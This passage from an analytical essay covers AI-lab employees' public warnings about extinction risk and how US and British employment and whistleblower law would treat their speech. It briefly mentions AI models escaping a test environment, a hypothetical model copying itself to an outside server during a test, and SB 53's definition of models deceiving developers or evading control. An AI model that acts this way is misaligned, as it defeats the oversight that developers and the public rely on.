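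In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the coming systems would be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises his complaint as twofold: the work could not withstand competitive pressure, and private companies should not be making this decision alone.

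Anthropic could no longer discipline Coxon, a former employee, but it could discipline the two colleagues who backed him. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" In the same post, he estimated the odds of extinction at above 10% and admitted that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. He thought the company was trying its best, but said it was "not clearly on track" to find such a plan. He said the risk from current models was low, but he was worried about what AI systems might build once they began improving their own successors.

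Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, began his thread by saying that he was not writing for Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". They carried on, he said, because of commercial incentives and the fear of less responsible rivals. He said that researchers could "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour but could not reliably align them. He stayed at Anthropic because he hoped his safety research would make the worst outcomes less likely. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

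Hubinger's post was harder for a press office to handle than Marks's. It had no disclaimer, used "we", and described the state of the company's own work. Marks made a claim about what his senior colleagues privately believed, but he spoke of AI developers in general.

The business newspaper City AM kept Marks's disclaimer, but Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, quoted Marks without it in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Newport wrote that "multiple representatives of an American company" were claiming to be building a weapon of mass destruction. His title presented the opinions of a few employees as a threat by their employer, which is what communications departments fear. Employees can do little to prevent this, because anyone who quotes them can leave out the disclaimer.

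Critics explained the posts in two ways. Axios wrote that people saw Hubinger's, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as "either a nightmare communications gaffe or a calculated dose of fear marketing". ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for marketing professionals, treats it as a blunder and argues that the colleagues who publicly agreed with the critic who left were a bigger problem than the critic himself.

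People who suspect that warnings about AI are marketing point out that a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Anthropic has also long benefited from its reputation for caution. The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that talking about existential risk did the company little harm for five years, because it set Anthropic apart from its rivals and helped it recruit people such as Coxon.

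But a planned stunt would have been strange. Coxon told Axios that he had resigned after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills (2026), who interviewed him, adds in *Scoop* that he still owned equity in OpenAI, which his post also attacked. Hubinger and Marks had not given up anything comparable. Even so, "we have no plan" is a poor way to win over companies choosing a supplier, and Anthropic was in its pre-listing quiet period, when lawyers want less publicity.

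The blunder explanation fits the timing better, but it assumes that Anthropic wanted its staff to stay silent, and the company's response gives little sign of that. Anthropic didn't answer the Associated Press's request for comment on the resignation. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had "always been transparent" that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* also quotes the company's support for a "lawful, verifiable way" for AI developers to pace their releases together. The spokesperson did not correct Hubinger or Marks, or distance the company from them.

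The most likely explanation is that the two men said what they thought. Hubinger's estimate was within the range his own chief executive had given. Sincere posts can still help or hurt the company, so knowing the men's motives wouldn't tell us whether Anthropic was wise to allow them.

The posts did do Anthropic some harm. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the company's share offering "must be paused" until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic,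 so the posts were not the reason the company lost that customer.

Anthropic still published its prospectus in October. The effect on ordinary customers is hard to see. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter that ended three weeks after the posts was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, but three weeks is too short for a boycott to show up in the accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that revenue disappointing by the company's standards, and blames stronger rival models and customers' complaints about its products.

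Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had responded to the row with a satirical prospectus, in which the company could not guarantee that its products would "not precipitate the collapse of civilization". The real prospectus was surprisingly similar. In it, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared the concern, which it could hardly have denied after Hubinger's post. Its staff had said much the same thing more bluntly. Mowshowitz thinks the company still played the danger down by mentioning extinction briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem.

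There are no reports of Anthropic disciplining Hubinger, Marks or Benton. The public would not know if the company had privately reprimanded them or told other staff not to follow their example.

A manager could not have predicted how far Coxon's resignation would spread. Sharma had left the same company over similar fears and drawn perhaps a hundredth of the audience. Lichtenberg suggests that by September Americans had turned against data centres and were more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right. It is also an unfair measure of how badly an employee has behaved, since two people can write nearly the same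 post and only one of them may cause a crisis.

### Letters and donations

Marks also said he had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By September the letter had roughly 1,400 signatures. It followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment.

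Signing the letter did not put employees much at odds with their companies. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself joined the appeal, and the signatories included some of its co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to stop. It would also have been hard for a company to punish employees for signing without punishing its own leaders or explaining why it had spared them. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) records that within days of Coxon's post, the chief executives of several AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown.

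Some OpenAI employees have donated to a political group that opposes one backed by the company's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, supports Leading the Future, a political network that announced more than $100 million in funding when it launched in 2025. He and his wife Anna have each given it $12.5 million, half of what they have promised. The network says it supports federal rules on AI but opposes policies that would stifle innovation. In July 2026 WIRED reported that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a group founded partly to counter Brockman's network and to support candidates who want tighter safety rules.

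Most of that came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave $200,000 and told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Three other named researchers gave $5,000 each (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). One of them, Julie Steele, wrote in September, in a personal capacity, that the industry needed to slow down. The donations were more embarrassing than threatening, since Guardrails had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, against almost $76 million for Leading the Future's main fund.

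OpenAI does not seem to have punished any of the donors. After staff challenged the company about Leading the Future at a meeting in May, OpenAI said that Brockman, its president, had donated in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. It would then have been hard for it to argue that a research engineer's donation did speak for the company. Bruce Freed, who runs a non-profit that presses companies to disclose political spending, told Fearn that the "serious risk" lies in contributions by top executives. Sneha Revanur, founder of the AI policy group Encode, thought the donations suggested that OpenAI's staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly.

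### Tolerated and punished speech

The table sets these cases beside two at xAI in which people lost their jobs.

| Speech | Company | Position of the speaker | Closeness to what executives say | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and Marks: AI may cause human extinction | Anthropic | Team leaders | Close, though blunter | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Several | All levels, including co-founders | Very close at Anthropic | None |
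| Donations to Guardrails Alliance | OpenAI | Researchers and engineers | Opposed to the president's own spending | None |
| Druggan: superintelligence is worth the risk of extinction | xAI | Poorly documented | Opposed to Musk's stated loyalty to humanity | Left, probably dismissed |
| De Kraker: a ranking that put Grok 3 below OpenAI's models | xAI | Member of a data team | At odds with Musk's promotion of Grok | Resigned rather than delete it |

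Agreement with the boss seems to explain some of these cases but not all. Hubinger repeated what Amodei had said, and Druggan defended a view that Musk had opposed in an argument with Larry Page. But the OpenAI employees whose donations countered their president's political spending apparently kept their jobs. Seniority doesn't explain this either, since most of the named donors are ordinary researchers.

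The content of the speech may matter more. All the tolerated speakers wanted to protect people from AI, while Druggan was willing to put them at risk. That difference would fit a judgement that he was unfit for the job, but it would fit a fear of bad publicity equally well, because the public finds the succession view repellent. Perhaps xAI is also stricter than Anthropic and OpenAI, since it was prepared to threaten De Kraker over a harmless ranking he posted that had nothing to do with humanity's future.

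The few cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the most useful comparisons are missing. Nobody at Anthropic is on record as telling a parent that human extinction would be an acceptable trade-off, and there is no well-documented case of an xAI engineer publicly giving a 10% chance of extinction. Musk might have welcomed such an estimate, since he has put the risk as high as 20%.

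Tolerating Hubinger's post may also have been less damaging to Anthropic than dismissing him. By the time managers read it, Coxon's post was on its way to 100 million views, and dismissing the head of alignment science for agreeing with Coxon would have looked like proof that Coxon was right. Hubinger would also have been very hard to replace. Neither consideration would have protected a junior engineer who posted the same words in a quiet week.

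## Does the law protect an opinion about AI?

Suppose an AI company dismisses two employees for what they posted about AI. One wrote "it would be fine if AI replaced us", and the other wrote "I put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent". Both posted in the evening, from personal accounts on their own phones, and revealed nothing confidential. No court is known to have ruled on a dismissal over either view, so the answers below are predictions based on judgments about other subjects. In most US states the two would have no claim, because employment is at will and the First Amendment does not bind private firms. A few states make exceptions, as does federal labour law, and British law takes a different approach.

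| Law | "It would be fine if AI replaced us" | "I put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent" |
|---|---|---|
| California, political activity | Doubtful, better if the employee campaigns for the idea | Doubtful alone, strong as part of a call for regulation |
| New York, off-duty activity | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Connecticut, free speech | Probably protected, unless it damages the employee's work or working relationships | Probably protected, with less risk of such damage |
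| US federal labour law | Not protected | Not protected, unless staff are jointly raising a problem with their own jobs |
| Britain, philosophical belief | Perhaps protected, if a serious belief lies behind it | Probably not alone, perhaps as part of a moral conviction |

### California

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to adopt any rule or policy that controls, or tends to control, employees' "political activities or affiliations". Section 1102 forbids employers to threaten employees with dismissal to make them take up or give up a political activity. Breaking either section is a misdemeanour, and the employee can sue for damages.

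Neither section defines political activity. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph* (1979), the California Supreme Court refused to limit the term to party politics and took it to mean "the espousal of a candidate or a cause", together with some action to persuade other people. Legal Aid at Work's *Your Right as an Employee to Engage in Political Activity* gives wearing a symbolic armband and taking part in a lawsuit as examples.

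Signing "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to act, almost certainly counts as political activity, as does giving money to Guardrails Alliance, which some OpenAI employees did. A post that only estimates the risk of extinction is harder to classify, because it makes a forecast and doesn't support a cause. Someone could put the risk above 10% and still oppose every proposed AI law. If the employee adds that Congress should ban superintelligence, the post becomes plainly political.

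The succession post names no law or candidate either. Its author could argue that AI succession is a cause, with its own symposiums and opponents, and that supporters win people over by posting. Michael Druggan's arguments with strangers on X would be better evidence of this than a single remark. But the gay rights movement wanted changes in the law, while someone who would not mind being replaced by AI may want nothing from the government.

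These sections may not help someone who speaks as part of their job. *Napear v. Bonneville International Corporation*, decided on 3 September 2026, involved a radio host who lost his job over a tweet about Black Lives Matter. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, predicted that California's highest court would let employers limit political speech by staff in a professional capacity. The host's contract included a social media policy under which the results of even his personal posts were "inseparably connected" with the company's image. He had tweeted from an account named after his show, and the court treated the tweet as professional speech.

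This reasoning is close to circular. Section 1101 forbids policies that control political activity, yet the court relied on a very broad policy to decide that the speech was not the host's own. If the same wording worked on everyone, an AI company could remove the protection by copying it into its contracts. It probably would not work on an ordinary engineer, who, unlike the host, is not a public figure paid to talk. The ruling is not binding precedent.

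It is harder to tell whether well-known team leaders are speaking personally or professionally. Evan Hubinger's use of "we" would help Anthropic argue that he was speaking professionally, while Samuel Marks's disclaimer would make it harder to argue the same about him.

The employee must also show that politics was the reason for the dismissal. Kelley and Torres (2024) describe a financial adviser who won a seat on a county board and refused to give up either position. His employer dismissed him, and the courts accepted its explanation that he could not do both jobs. An AI company would probably cite its reputation or the employee's fitness for the work. Those reasons are less convincing than a conflict between two jobs, because any damage to the company's reputation would come from the opinion itself. But Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester* warns that employees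 can lose their jobs if their politics significantly disrupts the business.

Another California law covers lawful conduct away from work. Gibson Dunn's *Free Speech in The Employment Context* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, describes it as generally protecting personal social media activity, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. But the law probably doesn't protect either post on its own, because in *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance Corp.* (2003) a state appeals court held that it only gives California's labour commissioner a way to enforce rights that employees already have.

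### New York and Connecticut

New York defines political activity much more narrowly. Under section 201-d of its Labor Law, the term means running for public office, campaigning for a candidate, or taking part in fund-raising for a candidate, a party or a political advocacy group. The law therefore protects an AI researcher who knocks on doors for a candidate on a day off, but not one who posts an estimate of the probability of extinction.

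The same section covers lawful recreation, such as sports, hobbies and reading, so an employee could try arguing that posting on X is a hobby. In *Cavanaugh v. Doherty* (1998), a state appeals court allowed a claim by a woman who said she had lost her job after an off-duty social discussion in which her political affiliations came up. But in *Kolb v. Camilleri* (2008), a federal judge held that picketing was not recreation, because the plaintiff had picketed in protest and not for leisure. A serious warning about extinction looks more like protest, though a flippant remark about being replaced might pass as leisure. Even if a post counted as recreation, the employer could rely on an exception for activities that create a material conflict with its business interests.

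Connecticut gives employees far more protection. Section 31-51q of its General Statutes makes any employer, public or private, liable for disciplining or dismissing an employee for exercising free-speech rights under the First Amendment or the state constitution. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 22-24* (2022) extended this to threats of discipline. CT Lawyer's *Emerging Questions for Connecticut's Employee Free Speech Statute* (2023) calls the state "almost entirely unique" in giving private workers such broad protection. An engineer at a private company in Connecticut has roughly the same speech rights that the *Pickering* case gave to a public schoolteacher.

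The statute covers only speech about a matter of public concern, and the survival of humanity surely is one. It does not apply if the post "substantially or materially" interfered with the employee's performance or their working relationship with the employer, which is harder to decide. An extinction estimate that the chief executive shares could hardly interfere with either. The company has a better argument about the succession post, especially if its author tests models for dangerous behaviour and colleagues stop trusting the results.

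Connecticut's highest court held in *Schumann v. Dianon Systems* (2012) that the statute's First Amendment protection does not cover what people say as part of their job duties. Three years later, in *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors*, it held that the state constitution gives wider protection, which can cover speech on the job about serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. A researcher whose job is to assess the dangers of AI might therefore have a claim over an internal report as well as a public post.

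Employers can still punish speech without firing anyone. Anderson (2025), in *First Amendment Protection Under Connecticut's Free Speech Statute*, objects that most courts read the word "discipline" so narrowly that a company may withdraw a promised promotion or bonus over an employee's speech. Few people build advanced AI in Connecticut, so the statute matters mainly to those who work remotely from there.

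### Speaking with colleagues about working conditions

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, a federal law that applies in every state, protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not workers have a union. To be protected, an employee must be acting with colleagues, speaking on their behalf or trying to start group action, and the subject must concern their interests as employees.

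In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that workers may appeal to lawmakers and the public about matters beyond their own workplace, but added that the link to their jobs can become too weak for the National Labor Relations Act to apply. One AI company employee's estimate of the probability of extinction involves no colleagues and has almost no link to the job, since extinction would affect staff as human beings, not as employees.

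But the same fear can become a labour issue. If several engineers wrote that the race to build superintelligence was making them work through the night, and that managers punished anyone who reported faults, they would be complaining about their hours and treatment. American staff would also be raising a working condition if they jointly asked to be released from a lifelong ban on criticism, as Google DeepMind's London researchers have done. Even "AI will replace us" could count as a labour complaint if "us" meant the company's own engineers and the author wanted them to demand better severance pay.

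James Damore tested these limits after Google dismissed him over his memo about women in technology. In January 2018 a lawyer in the labour board's general counsel's office advised that much of the memo was probably protected, since it was partly about how Google treated its workers. But she concluded that his claims about biological differences were too discriminatory and disruptive to be protected, and that Google had dismissed him only for those claims. Her advice was for the board's prosecutors and was not a ruling. Neither sample post would have as strong a claim to protection, because neither mentions how the company treats anyone.

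Staff who attack their employer's product run a further risk. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets calling their station's programmes poor. The technicians were in a contract dispute, but the leaflets did not mention it. An AI company could make a similar argument against employees who call its models a threat to humanity without connecting this to their jobs.

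Section 7 also excludes independent contractors, managers who set company policy, and supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. A high salary does not exclude anyone, but Hubinger and Marks lead teams, so they may well have no rights under the Act.

### Company rules and severance terms

The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, can strike down a company's rule before the company has used it against anyone. Under the Board's 2023 decision in *Stericycle*, its prosecutors must show that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage staff from using their section 7 rights. The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the job and is thinking of speaking up. The employer can keep the rule by proving that it advances a legitimate and substantial business interest that a narrower rule could not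 advance.

CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that this test has affected rules on social media and on talking to the press. A rule such as "Do not post anything that could embarrass the company" would probably fail, because it covers complaints about pay. The rule "Do not publish unreleased test results" would be much more likely to pass.

Showing that the rule is unlawful would rarely save an employee dismissed for either sample post. In *Continental Group* (2011), the Board held that discipline under an unlawful rule is itself unlawful only if section 7 protects what the employee did, or if the conduct at least raises similar concerns. A company could therefore have its social media policy struck down and still be free to dismiss someone for welcoming the replacement of humans by AI.

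In *McLaren Macomb*, also from 2023, a Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to 11 workers it was permanently laying off. In return, they had to agree, among other things, not to make statements to other employees or the general public that could "disparage or harm the image" of the hospital. Sidley's *U.S. Employers Need to Reconsider Use of Confidentiality and Nondisparagement Provisions* (2023) prints the clause. The Board held that merely offering such terms broke the law.

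OpenAI's exit papers contained a similarly broad clause until May 2024. A researcher with no supervisory powers who received such papers today could complain to the Board, normally within six months. Such a complaint is useful to people with strong views about AI because it challenges the clause itself and does not depend on what they later want to say.

The Board does not appear to have overruled either decision, but both are at risk of being overruled. In April 2026 it applied *McLaren Macomb* to a phone retailer whose non-disparagement terms were meant to be "as broad as possible", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026). By tradition the Board needs three votes to overturn a precedent, and it then had only two Republican members. The Senate confirmed a third on 7 August.

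*A New NLRB Majority*, a briefing by the law firm Taft, predicts that the Board will now reverse Biden-era precedents case by case over 12 to 24 months. SHRM's *NLRB General Counsel Targets Stericycle* reports that the Board's general counsel is already asking it to abandon *Stericycle* in a case involving Honeywell. In September the new majority reversed its first precedent, scrapping tests that had given workers leeway to lose their temper during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Employers may now find it easier to punish employees who argue angrily online about their working conditions.

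### Philosophical belief in Britain

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In Britain the Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to dismiss people because of a religious or philosophical belief, however recently they joined. The usual test of what counts comes from *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, said that it had made him redundant because of his beliefs about climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal set five requirements:

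1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief, and not an opinion based on the present state of information.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, is not incompatible with human dignity and does not conflict with the fundamental rights of others.

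"I put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent" sounds like an opinion based on the information now available, since the speaker would presumably lower the number after a breakthrough in alignment research. In *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), a magistrate did not want to place children with same-sex couples. He lost partly because he had said there was too little evidence about the effects, and a view about evidence was not a philosophical belief.

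Nicholson succeeded on this point although climate change is a scientific question. He also believed he had a moral duty to act, which affected how he travelled and what he bought. An AI researcher could follow his example by showing that they think it wrong to risk humanity's survival and have chosen their jobs or given away money accordingly. The percentage would then be part of a moral conviction.

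A forecaster without such a conviction can still claim unfair dismissal, since British employers need a fair reason to dismiss someone and must act reasonably. Employees normally qualify after two years' service, though this is due to fall to six months in January 2027. Those dismissed over their political opinions need no minimum service, which could help someone who had called for a ban on superintelligence.

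The succession post would initially be easier to defend, because it expresses a judgement about what would be good, which no experiment could refute. Its author would still have to prove that they meant it, and a one-line joke would not persuade a tribunal. Someone who had read the philosophers who defend human replacement, and could explain why they agreed with them, would probably meet the first four requirements.

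### Is the succession view worthy of respect?

The fifth requirement, that a belief be worthy of respect in a democratic society, is less strict than it sounds. Maya Forstater, a researcher at a think tank, lost her position after saying that people cannot change their sex. An employment tribunal held that her belief did not meet the requirement, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned that decision in 2021. UK Human Rights Blog's *Law and the Culture War* (2021) quotes the appeal tribunal's ruling that the requirement excludes only beliefs comparable to "pursuing totalitarianism, or advocating Nazism", or to promoting the gravest violence and hatred. Offensive and shocking beliefs can therefore qualify.

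No tribunal is known to have considered the AI succession view. A lawyer defending it would point out that it expresses no hatred, and that being content for humanity to end is different from trying to end it. Brown (2021), in *When is a belief not worthy of respect in a democratic society?*, explains that tribunals should not focus at this stage on how a person has manifested the belief, so a tribunal would have to leave even Druggan's remark to a parent until later.

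Academic support for the view would help too. The Discrimination Law Association (2021) stresses that the appeal tribunal noted how many people, including respected academics, shared Forstater's belief. The succession view is not widely shared, but a Turing Award winner and several published philosophers support it. In *Casamitjana v League Against Cruel Sports* (2020), an employment tribunal accepted ethical veganism as a philosophical belief, so British law already protects at least one belief that does not automatically put human interests first.

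The company's lawyer would reply that *Forstater* also excludes beliefs whose effect on other people's rights is "tantamount to the destruction of those rights". Human extinction is a very clear example, since it would end everyone's right to life without their consent. The requirement also mentions human dignity, and a person who thinks it acceptable for humans to die out once something cleverer arrives seems to deny that people have worth regardless of how clever they are.

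The company could also cite *Thomas v Surrey and Borders Partnership NHS Foundation Trust* (2024), in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal refused to protect a form of English nationalism that saw no place for Muslims in British society. Wishing everyone gone seems no more acceptable than wishing one group gone. The employee would answer that the succession view singles nobody out, but that would not reassure most people.

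Whether the law protects the view depends much on which version a person holds. The view that it would be no tragedy if people had fewer children until machines gradually inherited the world would probably meet the requirement. The view that developers should build a successor even if it killed people who had never agreed to it would probably fail. Druggan's view was between the two, since he accepted the risk of extinction but did not want extinction. A tribunal would more likely than not protect his position, because *Forstater* excludes few beliefs.

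### Dismissal over a post

If a belief qualifies, the leading case on punishing people for posting about it is *Higgs v Farmor's School*. Farmor's, a secondary school, dismissed its employee Kristie Higgs in January 2019 over Facebook posts about sex education, gender fluidity and same-sex marriage. The Court of Appeal ruled in February 2025 that the dismissal was unlawful discrimination. The UK Supreme Court refused the school permission to appeal that June, according to the court's page *Higgs (Respondent) v Farmor's School (Appellant)*, so the ruling stands.

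Law & Religion UK's *Conduct, dismissal from employment and Articles 9 & 10 ECHR* reproduces the judge's summary of the law. An employer may not dismiss somebody merely for expressing a protected belief, even to protect its reputation with people who object. It may act against an employee for how they expressed the belief, but it must show that the manner was objectively objectionable and that dismissal was proportionate.

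"It would be fine if AI replaced us" is mild in tone. If the belief behind it qualified for protection, a British company could not dismiss the person who said it because customers were horrified. Calling a parent selfish for wanting their child to live is ruder, and an employer could reasonably object. But the court found Higgs's dismissal excessive even though it accepted that the posts contained "derogatory sneers" and "stupidly rhetorical exaggeration" (quoted in Employment Law Worldview's *Stupidly rhetorical online posts*). A reprimand would be much easier to defend. Druggan would therefore probably have had a better claim in London than in San Francisco.

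A company worried about an employee's fitness for the job would have to look at their work. Brightmine, a human resources service, quotes the court as observing that nobody who investigated Higgs believed she would let her views influence how she treated pupils. Nor had anyone complained about her work in more than six years. An AI company could argue that safety testers are a special case, but its case would be much stronger if it could point to a test the person had skipped or a failure they had not reported.

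## When is a public warning protected as whistleblowing?

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. To qualify as a protected disclosure, a warning generally has to contain information about a breach of the law or a serious danger, the worker must have good reason to believe it, and the warning has to go to someone the law names. "AI will probably kill everyone" usually doesn't qualify because it is an opinion about the future and reveals no wrongdoing. A post on X usually doesn't qualify either, even if it is accurate, because American whistleblower laws rarely protect warnings to the general public.

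### Content, belief and recipient

In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2010), Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal used the example of a hospital to distinguish information from allegations. An employee who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks is giving information, while one who says only that the hospital is breaking health and safety rules is making an allegation. The Court of Appeal softened this distinction in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), ruling that an allegation can also count as information if it contains enough facts.

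An official could investigate the claim "Our new model copied itself to an outside server during a test, and my manager told me not to record it", but not the statement "I put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent". Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence falls between the two. An official could ask to see the plan, but it is probably not illegal to lack one for a system that doesn't exist yet.

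An employee's warning can be mistaken and still be protected. For example, a tester who finds no record of a required safety check and reports that the company skipped it can be protected even if another team had done the check without telling her. Someone who only repeats a rumour has a much weaker claim.

Lawmakers care about the recipient because a regulator can check an accusation without publishing the company's secrets, while nobody can take back a viral post. The recipient also affects whether the employee can be sued. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, people are immune from liability if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. They don't get this immunity for posting the secret on X. But favoring reports to regulators works badly when the regulator ignores the report, or when the danger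 is legal and no regulator is responsible for it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, includes whistleblower rules for AI developers (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The rules apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

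The rules protect only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The rules cover a safety tester, but they probably would not have covered a pre-training researcher such as Jacob Coxon. They also exclude contractors, who are not employees. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. This narrow coverage is a serious weakness because the engineers who build a model may be the first to notice that somebody has tampered with its test results.

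A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
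- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in the company's share price does not count as damage.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that their own employer's activities pose a specific danger. A forecast about AI in general does not meet that requirement, even if it predicts human extinction, which would exceed the 50-death threshold. The single-incident requirement also excludes a future in which people gradually hand over control to AI until they can't get it back.

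The employee can instead report that the developer has broken SB 53's safety and transparency rules, which does not require showing that anyone is in danger. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and most safety staff will find a breach of that framework easier to prove than a coming catastrophe. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable.

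SB 53 protects a report only if it goes to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists, the public, or outside safety groups such as METR. Constantin quotes House Democrats calling the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with such a group. SB 53 would not protect such sharing, even if the information showed that a catastrophe was close.

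Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising that staff need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. However, employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, while the ban on retaliation covers them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded fear could therefore make a report, be identified from its details, and have no protection.

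An employee punished for a protected report can sue, and a court may order the company to pay their legal fees. It can also issue an early injunction, for example to keep the person in their job while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant one, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. Separately, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each breach of the safety and transparency rules by a large developer, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This penalty does not apply to retaliation.

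### Section 1102.5 and the burden of proof

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is older and covers all employees, including an AI company's accountants and pre-training researchers. It protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency, to a supervisor, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It also forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in something illegal, or because they expect that person to make a report. An employer that retaliates can owe a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, plus other damages.

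The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of a law or regulation, but the breach need not be catastrophic. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report counts even if the recipient already knows about the breach. The employee in that case had complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages.

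Reporting a lawful policy merely because one thinks it unwise is not protected, a state appeals court held in *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012). Building superintelligence is legal, so an OpenAI engineer who tells the attorney general that nobody should build it is unprotected. But SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful to AI workers by turning some broken safety promises into violations of state law, which any employee can report to the government. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for people its own rules do not cover.

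Under section 1102.6, the employee must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it need not have been the main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint salesman said he had lost his job for reporting that his manager had told him to mistint slow-selling paint. A federal court had ruled against him because he could not show that the company's stated reason, poor performance, was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that employees do not have to show this. Under the same rule, an AI researcher whose employer says it fired them for a leak could still win even if the leak was real. SB 53 repeats the rule almost word for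 word for claims under its own whistleblower provisions.

### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

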